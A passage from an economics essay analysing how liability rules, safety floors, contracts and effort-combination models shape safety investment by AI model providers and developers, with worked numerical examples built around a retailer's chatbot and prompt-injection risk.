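The provider's payoff is δrβ₁ − c₀β₀², and the developer's is (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)². If either company refuses to take part, both get zero. Revenue rises with safety, so both companies have some reason to invest even without a regulator.

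Solving such a game starts with the last move. With no floor, the developer adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁ to whatever safety level it receives. This amount doesn't depend on β₀, so any cut in the provider's effort makes the finished product less safe by the same amount, and the product earns less. The provider takes this into account and chooses δr/2c₀. If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies share revenue equally, each adds 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50, and each company's payoff is 0.1875.

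Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it would have reached anyway, and requires nothing of the provider. If the provider cuts its effort, the developer must now make up the difference or leave the market. Holding the revenue share at one half, the formulas give the following outcome:

| | No floor | Floor of 0.49 on the developer |
|---|---|---|
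| Provider's effort | 0.25 | 0 |
| Developer's addition | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Provider's payoff | 0.1875 | 0.245 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.1875 | 0.0049 |

The provider loses a little revenue because the product is slightly less safe, but it saves the entire cost of its safety work. The developer does nearly twice as much safety work as before and stays in the market for almost no profit. Although the product is less safe, the companies' combined spending on safety nearly doubles, from 0.125 to 0.240, because the developer now has to make the expensive later improvements as well as the cheap early ones.

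The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small. With these costs and an equal split of revenue, however, every floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers final safety, and one just above 0.375 cuts it by almost a quarter.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor backfires in every game of this form in which both companies receive part of the revenue. A floor at or above the unregulated safety level can't backfire, since the developer must meet it. But if the floor is just below that level, the provider can let the developer barely comply, losing very little revenue while saving a substantial part of its own costs. When the floor is close enough to the unregulated level, the saving is always larger than the loss. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the provider receives more of the revenue.

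The collapse of the provider's effort to zero assumes that the companies keep the same revenue share after the regulator announces the floor. In the example in Laufer and colleagues' proof, the companies instead bargain again and choose the share that maximises their combined payoff. The provider then takes almost 88% of the revenue and makes an effort of 0.245, only slightly below its original 0.25. The floor still backfires, because final safety falls to 0.49, and the developer's payoff falls to zero.

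This effect also requires a weak floor. If the regulator required a finished product with a safety level of 1.0 and the companies still split revenue equally, a provider that did nothing would drive the developer out of the market and earn nothing itself. By the same formulas, the provider would raise its effort to about 0.29, more than it did without regulation. The product would be twice as safe as before, although the developer would again make no profit. A demanding requirement on one company can therefore increase the other's effort when each depends on the other's survival.

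### Requirements on both companies

Setting floors for both companies gives a better result. With a floor of 0.5 for the provider's model and 1.0 for the finished product, each company adds 0.5. Safety doubles from 0.50 to 1.0, and each company's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Laufer and colleagues prove that a pair of slightly higher floors can make both companies better off under any revenue split that gives each a share.

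An enforceable floor on safety work can make both the provider and the developer richer. Each company's safety work also raises the other's revenue, but neither counts that benefit when it decides how much to do. They could promise each other to do more, but once the provider had done its part, the developer would earn more by doing less than it had promised. A provider that foresaw this would not do the extra work either. The floor makes both promises credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes call for regulation of their own industry.

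They also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, with different floors and revenue shares. Both backfiring and mutual benefit occurred under each of the three bargaining methods they tried. Floors backfired when they were just below the unregulated safety level and applied mostly to the developer. The floors that benefited both companies put roughly equal demands on each.

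In another example, one provider supplies three developers in different fields. A floor of 1.2 on the developers alone made two of the three products less safe and lowered the sum of the three safety levels. Adding a floor of 0.8 on the provider prevented this. A floor on the provider alone made all three products slightly safer, but Laufer and colleagues warn that regulating only the provider could give a "free pass" to developers who profit from dangerous uses.

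The simulations also suggest that a provider can withdraw from safety work in a way that is harder to see. When only the developer had to meet a minimum safety level, and work on performance could raise or lower the cost of safety work, the provider put all its effort into performance and left the developer to bring the product up to that level. Such a provider would still be investing heavily in its model, so a customer who looked at its total research budget would see no sign of neglect.

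### From a safety floor to an accountable party

Laufer and colleagues did not study the kind of accountability that CoSAI proposes, and the differences affect whether the problem arises and how large it is.

Their floor applies to the safety of the finished product, including the provider's contribution, so the developer has to make up for the provider's neglect. If the developer is accountable only for its own control, such as the limit on the order-lookup tool, it has no additional duty when the model is less resistant. The backfiring result is therefore a warning about making a developer accountable for every successful injection. CoSAI's division of the work, in which the model provider is accountable for the model's own weaknesses, is closer to placing a separate requirement on each company.

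But CoSAI sets no minimum level for either company and no penalty for missing one. In the model, strict penalties ensure that the developer will comply, so the provider can safely cut its own effort. A provider that doubted whether the work would be done would take a risk by relying on the developer. If accountability carries no financial consequences, naming an owner changes nobody's payoff, and effort would stay the same in all of these models. Companies might still change their effort out of habit or concern for their reputation, but the models don't cover those motives.

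The model also has no attacker looking for the layer that has done least. It treats a unit of safety from the provider as interchangeable with one from the developer, so a developer can always make up for an unsafe base model by spending enough. That may be impossible against prompt injection, because a developer who cannot retrain the base model has to work around its weaknesses. If so, the provider's withdrawal would do more harm than the modeled fall from 0.50 to 0.49.

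The costs are also highly simplified. Each company's costs rise with the square of its effort, although Laufer and colleagues expect nearly the same proof to work for cubes and higher powers. Each unit of safety adds the same revenue, so customers must be able to recognise a safer product and be willing to pay for it. If the furniture retailer cannot tell a resistant model from a vulnerable one, the provider may have little commercial reason to invest in resistance, and so little effort to withdraw once the developer is made accountable.

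## The case that prices and contracts undo the assignment

So far, each company has decided how much care to take based on its own share of the loss. But the companies at different layers of an AI product also buy from and sell to one another. A developer that must pay for every leak can pay the model provider for a more resistant model, and a provider that must pay for leaks can charge more for access. If such deals are easy to make, it may matter little which company the rule holds accountable.

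### Ranchers and farmers

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and eat the crops. Adding a third steer to the herd increases the damage by $3 a year. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, keeping the third steer costs him an extra $3 a year. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer would give him up to $3 a year to get rid of it, and he loses that money by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if the extra meat is worth more than $3 a year, so the herd is the same size whether or not the law makes him pay for the damage.

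The same reasoning applies to the chatbot. Suppose extra training against planted instructions would cost the provider $6,000 a year and prevent $20,000 in losses from leaks. The training happens whether the provider or the developer is liable for leaks. A liable provider will do it to avoid the losses, while a liable developer can pay the provider to do it, at any price between $6,000 and $20,000.

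This also responds to the worry that a fully compensated party stops taking care. In another of Coase's examples, a farmer makes a $2 profit on land where cattle do $3 of damage. A liable rancher would rather pay the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the land unplanted, and the farmer would accept. Similarly, a developer that must compensate the retailer for every leak could offer a discount if the retailer keeps home addresses out of the order records. The discount gives the retailer a reason to do so, even though it would not bear the loss from a leak.

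Coase's argument still requires someone to settle who is liable at the start, because the parties cannot trade a duty that nobody has defined. That supports CoSAI's wish for clear assignments, but gives no reason to assign a duty to one company rather than another. The argument also assumes that bargaining costs nothing. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, a commentary on Coase's article, points out that he rejected this assumption as unrealistic later in the article.

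### One provider and several competing firms

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds this kind of bargaining into a model of the AI industry. One provider sells access to a language model to two or more competing firms. They might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the basic version, only the firms lose money when something goes wrong. The companies move in this order:

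1. The provider decides how much to invest in the safety of its model.
2. Each firm negotiates an access fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety work to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Tsoy measures safety work by the number of examples a company collects for safety training. Each firm's own contribution is

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

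where:

- k* is the number of examples the firm collects.
- n is the number the provider collects, plus one to stand for the model's safety before any extra training.
- ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general examples carry over to the firm's particular task, so that n^ρ is the provider's protection counted in the firm's own units.
- k_m is the total protection the firm wants when it has to pay for the last unit itself.

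The target k_m balances accident losses against the cost of preventing them. With total protection K, a firm's accident losses are Ab/K^β. Here b is the part of the accident cost that more training can remove, A measures how strongly higher costs reduce the firm's profit, and β measures how quickly accidents decline as examples accumulate. If each example costs the firm λ, it stops when one more would save less than λ, which gives k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)). If Ab is $10,000, β is 1 and an example costs $1, the target is 100, because the 101st example would save only about 99 cents.

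If the provider's protection is worth 40 units, each firm adds 60. If it is worth 100 or more, the firms add nothing, so at 120 they get an extra 20. The firms are free riding on the provider, but the combined level of protection never falls below 100. In the previous section's two-layer example, by contrast, neither company adjusted its effort to the other's.

In this version, the provider loses nothing from accidents but still has a reason to invest, because a safer model saves the firms money and they will pay more for access. With a flat subscription fee and equal bargaining power, the provider receives half of each firm's gain from using the model.

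If the provider receives only half of what the firms save, it will invest less than the industry would want. Suppose there are 160 firms, an example costs the provider $1 as well, and ρ is one half, so the provider needs 1,600 examples to give each firm 40 units of protection. One more unit would save the firms $160 in total, since each could collect one example fewer, but the provider would receive only $80. It therefore stops at 40 units, where another unit costs it about $80. If it received the full $160, it would continue to 80 units.

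Customers get 100 units of protection either way, because the firms make up the difference. But the industry spends about $11,200 on safety instead of $9,600, because 160 firms each do work that the provider could do once. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. The firms would together pay for more work by the provider, but separate negotiations don't produce that payment. When the provider's protection exceeds the firms' target, the firms add none of their own, so underpaying the provider can make products less safe.

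Competition has the opposite effect. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so the firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

### Splitting the liability

In an appendix, Tsoy makes the provider liable too. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, investment and profits do not change. The provider raises its fee to cover its new costs, and the firms can afford the increase because their own costs fall by the same amount. This is Coase's result applied to an AI supply chain, and it suggests that naming a different accountable party would change prices but not safety.

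The argument that prices and contracts undo the assignment applies only to dividing up an existing liability. New liability for the provider gives the companies more to gain from safety work but makes the whole business less profitable. Tsoy finds that investment rises if training can remove most of the new cost, and otherwise may fall.

The result also depends on Tsoy's change to the order of moves. In this version, the provider and each firm negotiate the firm's safety work together with the fee, because a liable provider wants to be sure the firm does its part. In effect, the contract can require the firm to add 60 units of safety work.

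If the firm instead chose its effort afterwards, as in the basic version, splitting the liability would matter. If half the accident losses of the firm with a target of 100 moved to the provider, the firm would compare the cost of each example with half the benefit, and its target would fall to about 71. If the provider supplied 40 units, the firm would add 31 instead of 60. Extra work by the provider wouldn't raise the total until the provider supplied more than 71 units, because up to that point the firm would cut its own work by the same amount. So the claim that assignment doesn't matter depends on the companies being able to write each other's effort into a contract and check it.

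### Why weak floors backfire in only one of the models

Laufer and colleagues found that a weak safety floor on the developer can make the finished product less safe. Tsoy finds no such effect. A floor below the firms' target changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces the provider's investment. If a regulator required 120 units in the example above, the provider would still supply 40 and each firm would add 80. Tsoy argues that the results differ because Laufer and colleagues simplified costs and did not model competition and bargaining directly.

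The most visible difference is that Laufer and colleagues' developer makes up for a less safe model only when a floor requires it, whereas Tsoy's firms do so anyway because they are aiming for a total of 100. So a floor of 99 gives the provider no help it didn't already have.

The timing of the negotiations could also explain the difference. In Tsoy's model, the companies agree on the fee after the provider has invested, so a provider that does less gets a lower fee. In the other model, they set the revenue share before the provider invests, so a provider that cuts back keeps its share while the developer pays for the extra work.

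We can test this by changing the timing in Laufer and colleagues' example. Suppose the companies negotiate a flat fee after the provider has done its safety work, and divide the gain equally. With no floor, the provider contributes 0.25 and the developer 0.50, for a final safety level of 0.75. With a floor of 0.74, if the provider did nothing, the developer would have to do all the work at a much higher cost, leaving less to share. The provider's payoff would drop from 0.1875 to about 0.096, so it keeps investing and the floor does no harm.

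But if the companies negotiated a revenue share at that later date, using the bargaining rule in Tsoy's model, a safety floor would backfire again. A floor of 0.50 would reduce final safety from about 0.55 to 0.50. Giving the provider a larger share normally discourages the developer's work, but the floor guarantees that work, so the companies can agree to give the provider more and accept less safety.

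Timing alone therefore doesn't explain the disagreement. Late negotiation prevents backfiring in this example when the fee is flat, because the developer then keeps all the extra revenue from its own safety work. In Tsoy's model, an early fee wouldn't make a weak floor backfire while the firms were still topping up. If a flat fee were fixed in advance, the provider would have no reason to invest, but the firms would reach 100 on their own.

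That last step assumes that a firm can always reach its target by spending enough. Tsoy considers everyday errors, such as rude answers or unqualified advice, which more training data can reduce. He excludes catastrophic risks, and his analysis has no attacker who adapts, so the earlier doubt about whether a developer can compensate for a vulnerable model applies here too.

### Where bargaining fails

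Even perfect bargaining between companies protects only the people who take part in it. The filter described earlier would cost the retailer's developer $10,000 a year and prevent $30,000 of losses, including $6,000 of the developer's own. If another $10,000 of those losses would fall on the retailer, the two companies together save $16,000 and can agree to buy the filter. If the retailer's share is only $3,000, they save $9,000 and won't buy it. Customers would then lose $21,000 a year, and thousands of shoppers won't negotiate with a chatbot developer to prevent that. Moving liability from one company to the other doesn't help in this case, because the two companies together need to bear more of the customers' losses before they will buy the filter.

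Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers. When he adds this harm in an appendix, the best level of safety investment usually differs from the market's. It is not always higher, because safer models lead firms to sell more, and more sales can mean more accidents.

Bargaining can also fail when the accountable company is worth less than the harm it could cause. Suppose a developer worth $200,000 is accountable for a $5 million leak that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, but the developer counts only $2,000 of it because it can't lose more than it has. A precaution that halves the risk would therefore save $25,000 a year overall but only $1,000 for the developer, which won't spend $10,000 on it or pay the provider that much to take it. A provider with billions in revenue would pay for the precaution if it were liable instead.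 So when one company is rich and the other is not, it matters a good deal which one is accountable, provided that the accountable company has to pay for the harm.

Negotiation also costs money. In the earlier example, $6,000 of training would prevent $20,000 of losses, a gain of $14,000. If paying lawyers and engineers to settle the terms would cost $15,000, a liable developer won't ask for the training, whereas a liable provider would do it without any negotiation. Tsoy's provider and firms exchange offers one pair at a time until they agree, but a small developer may just accept the provider's published price and standard terms. The provider may still offer a safer model to attract customers in general, but the price cannot reflect what this particular developer stands to lose.

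Finally, a buyer will pay for safety only if it can recognise it. In Tsoy's model, firms know how much the provider has invested when they negotiate the fee. If they did not, the fee could not reward the provider's work, and the provider would do none. Firms that expected this would add 99 units themselves to the baseline of one, so products would be as safe as before but at a higher cost. A firm that wrongly believed it was getting 40 units would add only 60 and end up with 61.

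Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI agents are making work cheap to produce while the human time needed to verify it stays scarce, so they expect checking to become a more serious bottleneck. Companies can then profit by deploying agents whose work nobody has properly checked, and part of the resulting risk falls on outsiders. Their argument is about the economy as a whole, but it casts doubt on a solution that requires every buyer to assess its supplier's safety.

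### Hidden effort on both sides

Companies already face this problem when they pay a specialist to help protect their networks. *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing* (Hui, Ke and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the retailer Target. In 2013 its security vendor, FireEye, detected an attack and alerted the company, but this was of little use because Target failed to act. Target lost more than 100 million customer records, at a cost of $148 million.

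Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013), in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*, studied contracts in which neither the security provider nor the client can see how hard the other is working. Under the usual contract, the provider pays the client a refund after a breach. Lee and colleagues prove that no refund brings out the best effort from both, because a larger refund encourages the provider's effort but discourages the client's.

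Liability didn't matter in Tsoy's appendix because the companies could agree on the firm's effort as well as the fee. When effort is hidden, they can only agree on payments that depend on the outcome, and the size of those payments then determines how much care each side takes.

Lee and colleagues propose a contract between a provider and at least two of its clients. When one client suffers a breach, the provider compensates the other clients and pays nothing to the one that was breached. If the breach costs that client $100,000, the provider pays the others $100,000 in total, so both the provider and the client have a full incentive to prevent it.

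This arrangement resembles the one in which each company pays the full loss and the second payment goes to the state, but companies might choose this one voluntarily. The contracting parties jointly lose any money paid to an outsider, so they have a reason to keep that payment small. Other clients who expect compensation will pay more for the service. Lee and colleagues find that adding an outside payment to an ordinary refund contract doesn't solve the problem.

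A model provider could in principle do the same, paying its other customers whenever an injection succeeded against one of them. But a single new attack might work against thousands of products at once, and the provider might be unable to pay. Hui and colleagues find that when the provider's ability to pay is limited, this kind of contract distorts effort more than their own alternatives do. They also note that it would be hard to negotiate. They surveyed contracts from eight security providers, including IBM, Verizon and BT, and none involved other clients.

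The refunds in those contracts were also small compared with the cost of a serious breach. Dell SecureWorks refunded one-thirtieth of the monthly charge for several services. On a monthly bill of $30,000, the refund would be $1,000, which would hardly affect how much the vendor spends to prevent a loss in the millions.

Hui and colleagues prefer to check the client's effort after a breach. Under their threshold contract, the provider compensates the client only if the client's effort reached an agreed level. The client does the agreed work to keep its right to compensation, and the provider, expecting the client to qualify, treats the loss as its own. If the check is accurate and the provider can afford to pay, both sides make the best level of effort. According to HKUST's (2021) summary of the research, Hui and colleagues oppose making the security provider fully accountable for clients'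 losses, because the quality of protection depends on both sides.

For the chatbot, a threshold contract might require the model provider to compensate the developer for an injection only if the developer had labelled product reviews as untrusted and limited the order-lookup tool to the signed-in customer's records. An investigator could check both conditions in the code and logs. A list of controls with named owners would help the companies write such a contract, because each would know what it had to be able to prove. The assignment would then affect how much care each company took, contrary to the idea that contracts make the assignment irrelevant.

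Such a contract does nothing until someone notices the breach. Cezar and colleagues (2014), in *Outsourcing Information Security*, point out that neither the client nor the security provider can be sure whether a breach has occurred, and that finding one often takes specialised work. They show that a provider hired both to prevent and to detect breaches has a strong incentive not to look for them. Hiring separate companies for the two jobs eases that problem but creates a different conflict of incentives. A retailer might never notice an injected instruction that sends a customer's address to an outside site, and a developer that must pay for every leak it finds has little reason to search the logs.

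## How separate efforts combine, and which liability rule fits

In most of the examples so far, one company's work can replace another's. But if carelessness in any single layer is enough to cause a leak, an owner who works twice as hard can't make up for the others' neglect, and a rule under which the others lose nothing from a leak does far more damage. The case for sole accountability depends heavily on how the layers' efforts combine.

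Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared the three rules for public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who provides them. Economists had usually assumed the additive rule, under which people tend to contribute too little. He showed that the shortfall is considerably smaller under the weakest-link rule and larger under the best-shot rule. When the lowest effort decides the result, anyone who cuts back also reduces their own protection. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Laboratory experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, supported the same ranking.

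### What two layers do when left alone

The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems. Two parties make efforts x₁ and x₂, which combine into F: their sum, their minimum or their maximum. The system works with probability P(F). Party i gains vᵢ if it works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, so its payoff is

P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

The best outcome for the two together maximises the sum of their payoffs.

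Suppose that P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), so each extra unit of combined effort removes about 63% of the remaining risk. A unit costs either company $10,000 a year. A successful attack would cost the model provider $40,000 and the developer $100,000, and nobody else would lose anything. In units of $10,000, the two companies therefore value preventing the attack at 4 and 10.

A company working alone adds effort until a little more effort would cost as much as it saves, which happens when ve^(−F) = 1, or F = ln v. The provider would stop at 1.39 units of effort and the developer at 2.30.

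Under the additive rule, the developer does everything. If the provider supplied 1.39 units, the developer would top up the total to 2.30. That is more protection than the provider wants to pay for, so the provider would cut back and the developer would make up the difference until the provider was doing nothing. The attack then succeeds 10% of the time. The best total for the two companies is ln 14, or 2.64 units, which would reduce the risk to 7%. The companies therefore underinvest, but only mildly, since moving to the best total would save them only about $600 a year in combined losses and spending.

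Varian treats the best-shot rule as equivalent, with the developer again supplying 2.30 units. However, a worse outcome is also possible with these numbers, in which the provider supplies 1.39 units and the developer supplies none. The developer can no longer top up the provider's work. It would have to spend $23,000 on a stronger control of its own, and cutting the risk from 25% to 10% is worth only $15,000 to it. So it doesn't build one, and one attack in four succeeds. Naming the developer as owner of the control could prevent this even without a change in liability, because both companies would then know who was expected to act.

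Under the weakest-link rule, neither company gains by doing more than the other. The provider will match the developer only up to 1.39 units. Any shared level from zero to 1.39 is an equilibrium, meaning neither company can gain by changing its effort alone. At 1.39 units each, the best of these equilibria, the attack succeeds a quarter of the time. The best level for the two together is lower than under the additive rule, because raising the minimum takes work from both. It satisfies 14e^(−F) = 2, which gives 1.95 units each and a 14% risk.

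The company with the most to lose relative to its costs sets the level of protection under the additive rule, while the one with the least to lose relative to its costs sets it under the weakest-link rule. Varian concludes that adding parties whose costs vary makes systems more reliable under the additive rule, because a new party may have lower costs than any existing one, but less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because the new party may be the most reluctant.

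If every layer is identical, the weakest-link problem disappears. Five layers that each value success at 4 would choose at most 1.39 units each, which is also the best level for the group. Under the additive rule, those five layers would still supply only 1.39 units in total, although the best total for the group is 3.00.

### Full loss on one company, or a standard of care for each

The table shows how much protection F the provider and developer reach under different liability rules. In the last row, effort becomes more expensive as a company does more of it.

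| How efforts combine | Each bears its own loss | Best level | One company pays for everything | Correct due-care standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2.30 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Best-shot | 2.30 or 1.39 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Weakest-link | 0 to 1.39 | 1.95 | 0 | 1.95 |
| Additive, rising costs | 1.96 | 2.44 | 1.96 | 2.44 |

Start with the additive rule. If the developer must repay the provider's loss, it stands to lose $140,000 and raises its effort to 2.64 units. The provider, now fully compensated, does nothing. That causes no harm here, since the best outcome needs only one company to work. (Varian's printed formula adds the payment to the liable party's payoff; his result requires subtracting it.)

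Which company is liable matters more when their costs differ. Suppose the provider can make the same effort for half the price. If each company bears its own loss, the developer still makes all the effort, because its stake is ten times its unit cost and the provider's is only eight times. Their combined losses and spending total about $37,000 a year. Putting the whole loss on the developer lowers this total only to $36,400. Putting it on the provider raises protection to 3.33 units and lowers the total to $21,700, so almost all the benefit comes from making the least-cost avoider liable.

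Under the weakest-link rule, making one company strictly liable leads both to stop spending on safety. If the developer has to compensate the provider in full, the provider has no reason to spend anything. The lowest effort is then zero, so the developer's own spending would achieve nothing, and it stops too. The same happens if the provider has to compensate the developer. In this model, every attack then succeeds, at a cost of $140,000 a year, compared with $62,700 in the better equilibrium when each company bears its own loss.

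In the earlier two-layer example, making each company pay the full loss, with the second payment going to the state, gave the best result when efforts added up. Under the weakest-link rule, it can lead to overspending, because each company would weigh the full $140,000 against its own spending and ignore what the other had to spend to keep up. Both would be willing to go to 2.64 units, above the best level of 1.95. Their combined cost at 2.64 units, excluding the payment to the state, would be $62,800, so overspending would waste about as much as underinvesting at 1.39 units.

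Varian's answer is a due-care rule. The law sets a standard of 1.95 units for each company, and a company that falls short must pay the other's loss if an attack succeeds. If both meet the standard, the provider spends $19,500 and expects to lose another $5,700 to attacks. If the provider alone falls just short, it spends nearly as much and can expect to pay a further $14,300 in damages. The provider therefore complies, and so does the developer, for similar reasons.

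Varian cautions that other equilibria can remain under the weakest-link rule, and sees the legal standard partly as a focal point that helps the parties settle on the best one. In this example, the standard is more than a focal point, because a careful company can recover its losses from a careless one. Each company therefore does better by meeting the standard than by falling short, whatever it expects the other to do.

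It is difficult to find the right standard and check that each company has met it. If a court demanded 3.0 units, both companies would still comply, and the annual cost would be $67,000 instead of $58,900. If it demanded too little, they could stop there without paying damages. The threshold contract proposed by Hui and colleagues is a private version of the same rule. CoSAI's framework specifies who should have done what but doesn't set the level of effort that a due-care rule needs to work here.

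The last row of the table returns to the additive rule but uses the rising costs of the earlier two-layer example, so x units cost a company x²/2 in total, this time in tens of thousands of dollars. If each company bears its own loss, the provider supplies 0.56 units and the developer 1.40, for a total of 1.96. As before, making the developer pay for everything leaves that total unchanged, but it raises the annual cost of losses and spending from about $31,100 to $38,900.

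The best arrangement has each company supply 1.22 units, at a cost of $27,100, and a due-care standard of 1.22 units for both would achieve it. Varian mentions such complications only briefly. He calls his strict liability result "somewhat delicate" and notes that the argument for a due-care rule works regardless of how efforts combine.

### When one layer acts first

A model provider usually finishes training before a developer builds on the model. Varian shows that under the additive rule, this order can reduce protection but never raise it. The provider knows that the developer will fill at least part of any gap, so it may leave the work to the developer.

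With the original stakes and constant costs, if the provider moves first, it still does nothing and the developer still supplies 2.30 units of effort. If the developer moves first, it can also do nothing, knowing that the provider will then supply 1.39 units to protect itself. The developer prefers this to paying for 2.30 units, and the risk of a successful attack rises from 10% to 25%. The developer would supply the effort itself only if its own loss from a successful attack were above roughly $148,000.

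Varian advises letting the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost move first. In AI development the provider always moves first, which fits this advice when the developer has more at stake. The order conflicts with the advice when the provider has more at stake, perhaps because a well-publicised leak would damage its reputation with thousands of other customers. The provider might then train the model less thoroughly and rely on a developer that wants only modest protection.

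Acting in turn helps under the weakest-link rule because the first company knows that the second will match it up to a point, so it has no reason to settle for one of the lower equilibria. The result is 1.39 units, the best the companies can reach without a change in liability. This assumes that the second company can see how much the first has done, but a developer often can't see how much safety work went into a model's training.

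### Between the extremes

Real defences may fall between these rules. The developer's extra filtering might make up for some weakness in the model, though less and less as the gap between them grows. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational Public Goods*, define "weaker-link" goods as those for which smaller contributions have the greater marginal effect, and "better-shot" goods as those for which larger contributions do.

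Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, cover the whole range with one formula:

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here gᵢ is party i's contribution, βᵢ is its weight, and G is the resulting level of the public good. If ρ is 1 and every weight is 1, G is the sum of the contributions. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, G approaches the lowest contribution, and as ρ rises towards infinity, G approaches the highest.

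When ρ is below 1, Cornes and Hartley find a single equilibrium under ordinary assumptions about what people want, so the companies don't have to guess which of many possible effort levels the others will choose. When ρ is above 1, there are usually several equilibria, each with different companies doing the work, and naming an owner can help most in this case. When ρ is below zero, more effort by others makes a company's own effort more productive, which can outweigh the temptation to free ride. A provider that improved its model could then lead the developer to do more work.

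Their result also casts doubt on the figure of 1.39 for the weakest-link rule. Hirshleifer and Varian both expected the parties to settle on the best equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley follow the single equilibrium as ρ falls towards the weakest-link case, and find that it doesn't usually lead to the best one. For the provider and developer, the same calculation ends at 1.05 units, which leaves a 35% risk of a successful attack. Protection improves only if both companies do more, so neither gets the full return on its own extra work. Cornes and Hartley add that experiments haven't supported Hirshleifer and Varian's more optimistic assumption either.

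### Whom the retailer should pay

The furniture retailer could pay its suppliers a bonus for every period without a leak, instead of relying on the law. In *Combinatorial Agency*, Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2006) worked out which parties a customer should pay when it can see the result but not their effort.

In their example, a company's control works with probability 1/4 if the company makes no effort and 3/4 if it does. If the effort costs $1,000, it is worthwhile only when the bonus is at least $1,000 divided by the resulting increase in the chance of success.

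Suppose first that both controls must work to stop a leak. If only one company makes an effort, it raises the chance of success from 1/16 to 3/16, so it needs a bonus of $8,000. If the other company is already making an effort, the chance rises from 3/16 to 9/16, and a bonus of $2,667 is enough. Each company's effort therefore lowers the bonus the other needs. As a result, the retailer pays both companies if success is worth more than $6,000 to it, and otherwise pays neither.

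Now suppose that either control is enough to stop the leak. The first company's effort raises the chance of success from 7/16 to 13/16, and the company needs $2,667 to make that effort. When both companies make an effort, each adds only 2/16, because the other would probably have stopped the leak anyway. Each then needs $8,000, so hiring the second company triples the price of the first. The retailer pays one company once success is worth about $5,800, but doesn't pay the second until success is worth about $42,700.

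If the retailer could order the companies to make an effort and reimburse their costs, it would want the second company's help at any value from $8,000 up. Between $8,000 and $42,700, a second control is worth more than it costs to run, but a retailer looking after its own interests would pay for only one. The retailer writes the contract and counts the extra bonus money as a cost, even though that money only moves between the three companies and costs them nothing as a group. A customer may therefore make one supplier solely responsible even when the additional protection would be worthwhile.

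Babaioff and colleagues also measured how much total benefit can be lost when effort is hidden, dividing the total benefit when the customer can dictate effort by the total benefit under the customer's preferred contract. In the example, the ratio is at most 3.67 when both controls must work and 1.46 when either is enough. When every control must work, the ratio grows without limit as more parties join. The journal version of the paper, *Combinatorial agency* (2012), concludes that the value of monitoring effort depends crucially on whether the parties' actions replace or reinforce each other. Audits of each layer's work should therefore be worth most when every layer has to work.

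Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2014), in *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency*, found that when success by either of two companies is enough, the customer can sometimes gain more by having them make an effort only some of the time, at random, than by getting steady effort from a fixed set of companies. This never helps when all the companies must succeed. The researchers regard such arrangements as unstable, and a security contract that encouraged intermittent effort would be hard to defend to customers.

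### Dividing the bill by carelessness

Courts often split damages among several injurers according to how careless each was. Guttel and Leshem (2014) show in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* that this rule can lead injurers to take either too little care or too much.

Two manufacturers each supply a component of a product and are strictly liable for harm to consumers. A component is defective with probability 2/3 if its maker is careless and 1/3 if its maker is careful. An accident causes a loss of 90, and care costs 16. Each manufacturer's share of the damages is proportional to the chance that its component was defective, so a careless one pays twice as much as a careful one.

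First, suppose an accident happens only if both components fail. The expected loss is 40 if neither manufacturer takes care, 20 if one does and 10 if both do. One manufacturer should take care, since that saves 20 at a cost of 16. But taking care would cut that manufacturer's own expected bill only from 20 to 6⅔, and the rest of the benefit would go to the other manufacturer. Neither takes care, because the saving of 13⅓ is less than the cost of 16.

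If a single defective component is enough to cause an accident, the expected loss is 80 when neither manufacturer takes care, 70 when one does and 50 when both do. Neither should take care, because it would cost them 32 together to reduce the loss by 30. But a manufacturer that takes care alone cuts its expected liability from 40 to 23⅓, mostly by shifting blame to its partner. This saves it slightly more than the 16 it spends on care. Both therefore take care, and each ends up with costs of 41 instead of 40.

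Guttel and Leshem don't compare these shares with sole liability, but their figures make the comparison possible. The table shows expected losses plus spending on care, and adds cases in which care is cheaper and both manufacturers should take it.

| When an accident happens | Cost of care | Who should take care | Lowest total cost | One manufacturer pays everything | Shares by carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
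| Both components fail | 16 | One | 36 | 36 | 40 |
| Both components fail | 8 | Both | 26 | 28 | 26 |
| Either component fails | 16 | Neither | 80 | 80 | 82 |
| Either component fails | 12 | Both | 74 | 80 | 74 |

In these four cases, sole liability works best when at most one company should act, and proportional shares work best when both should. Choosing the wrong rule causes the largest loss in the last row, where the company that is solely liable knows its partner will be careless. Its own care would then achieve little, so it is careless too.

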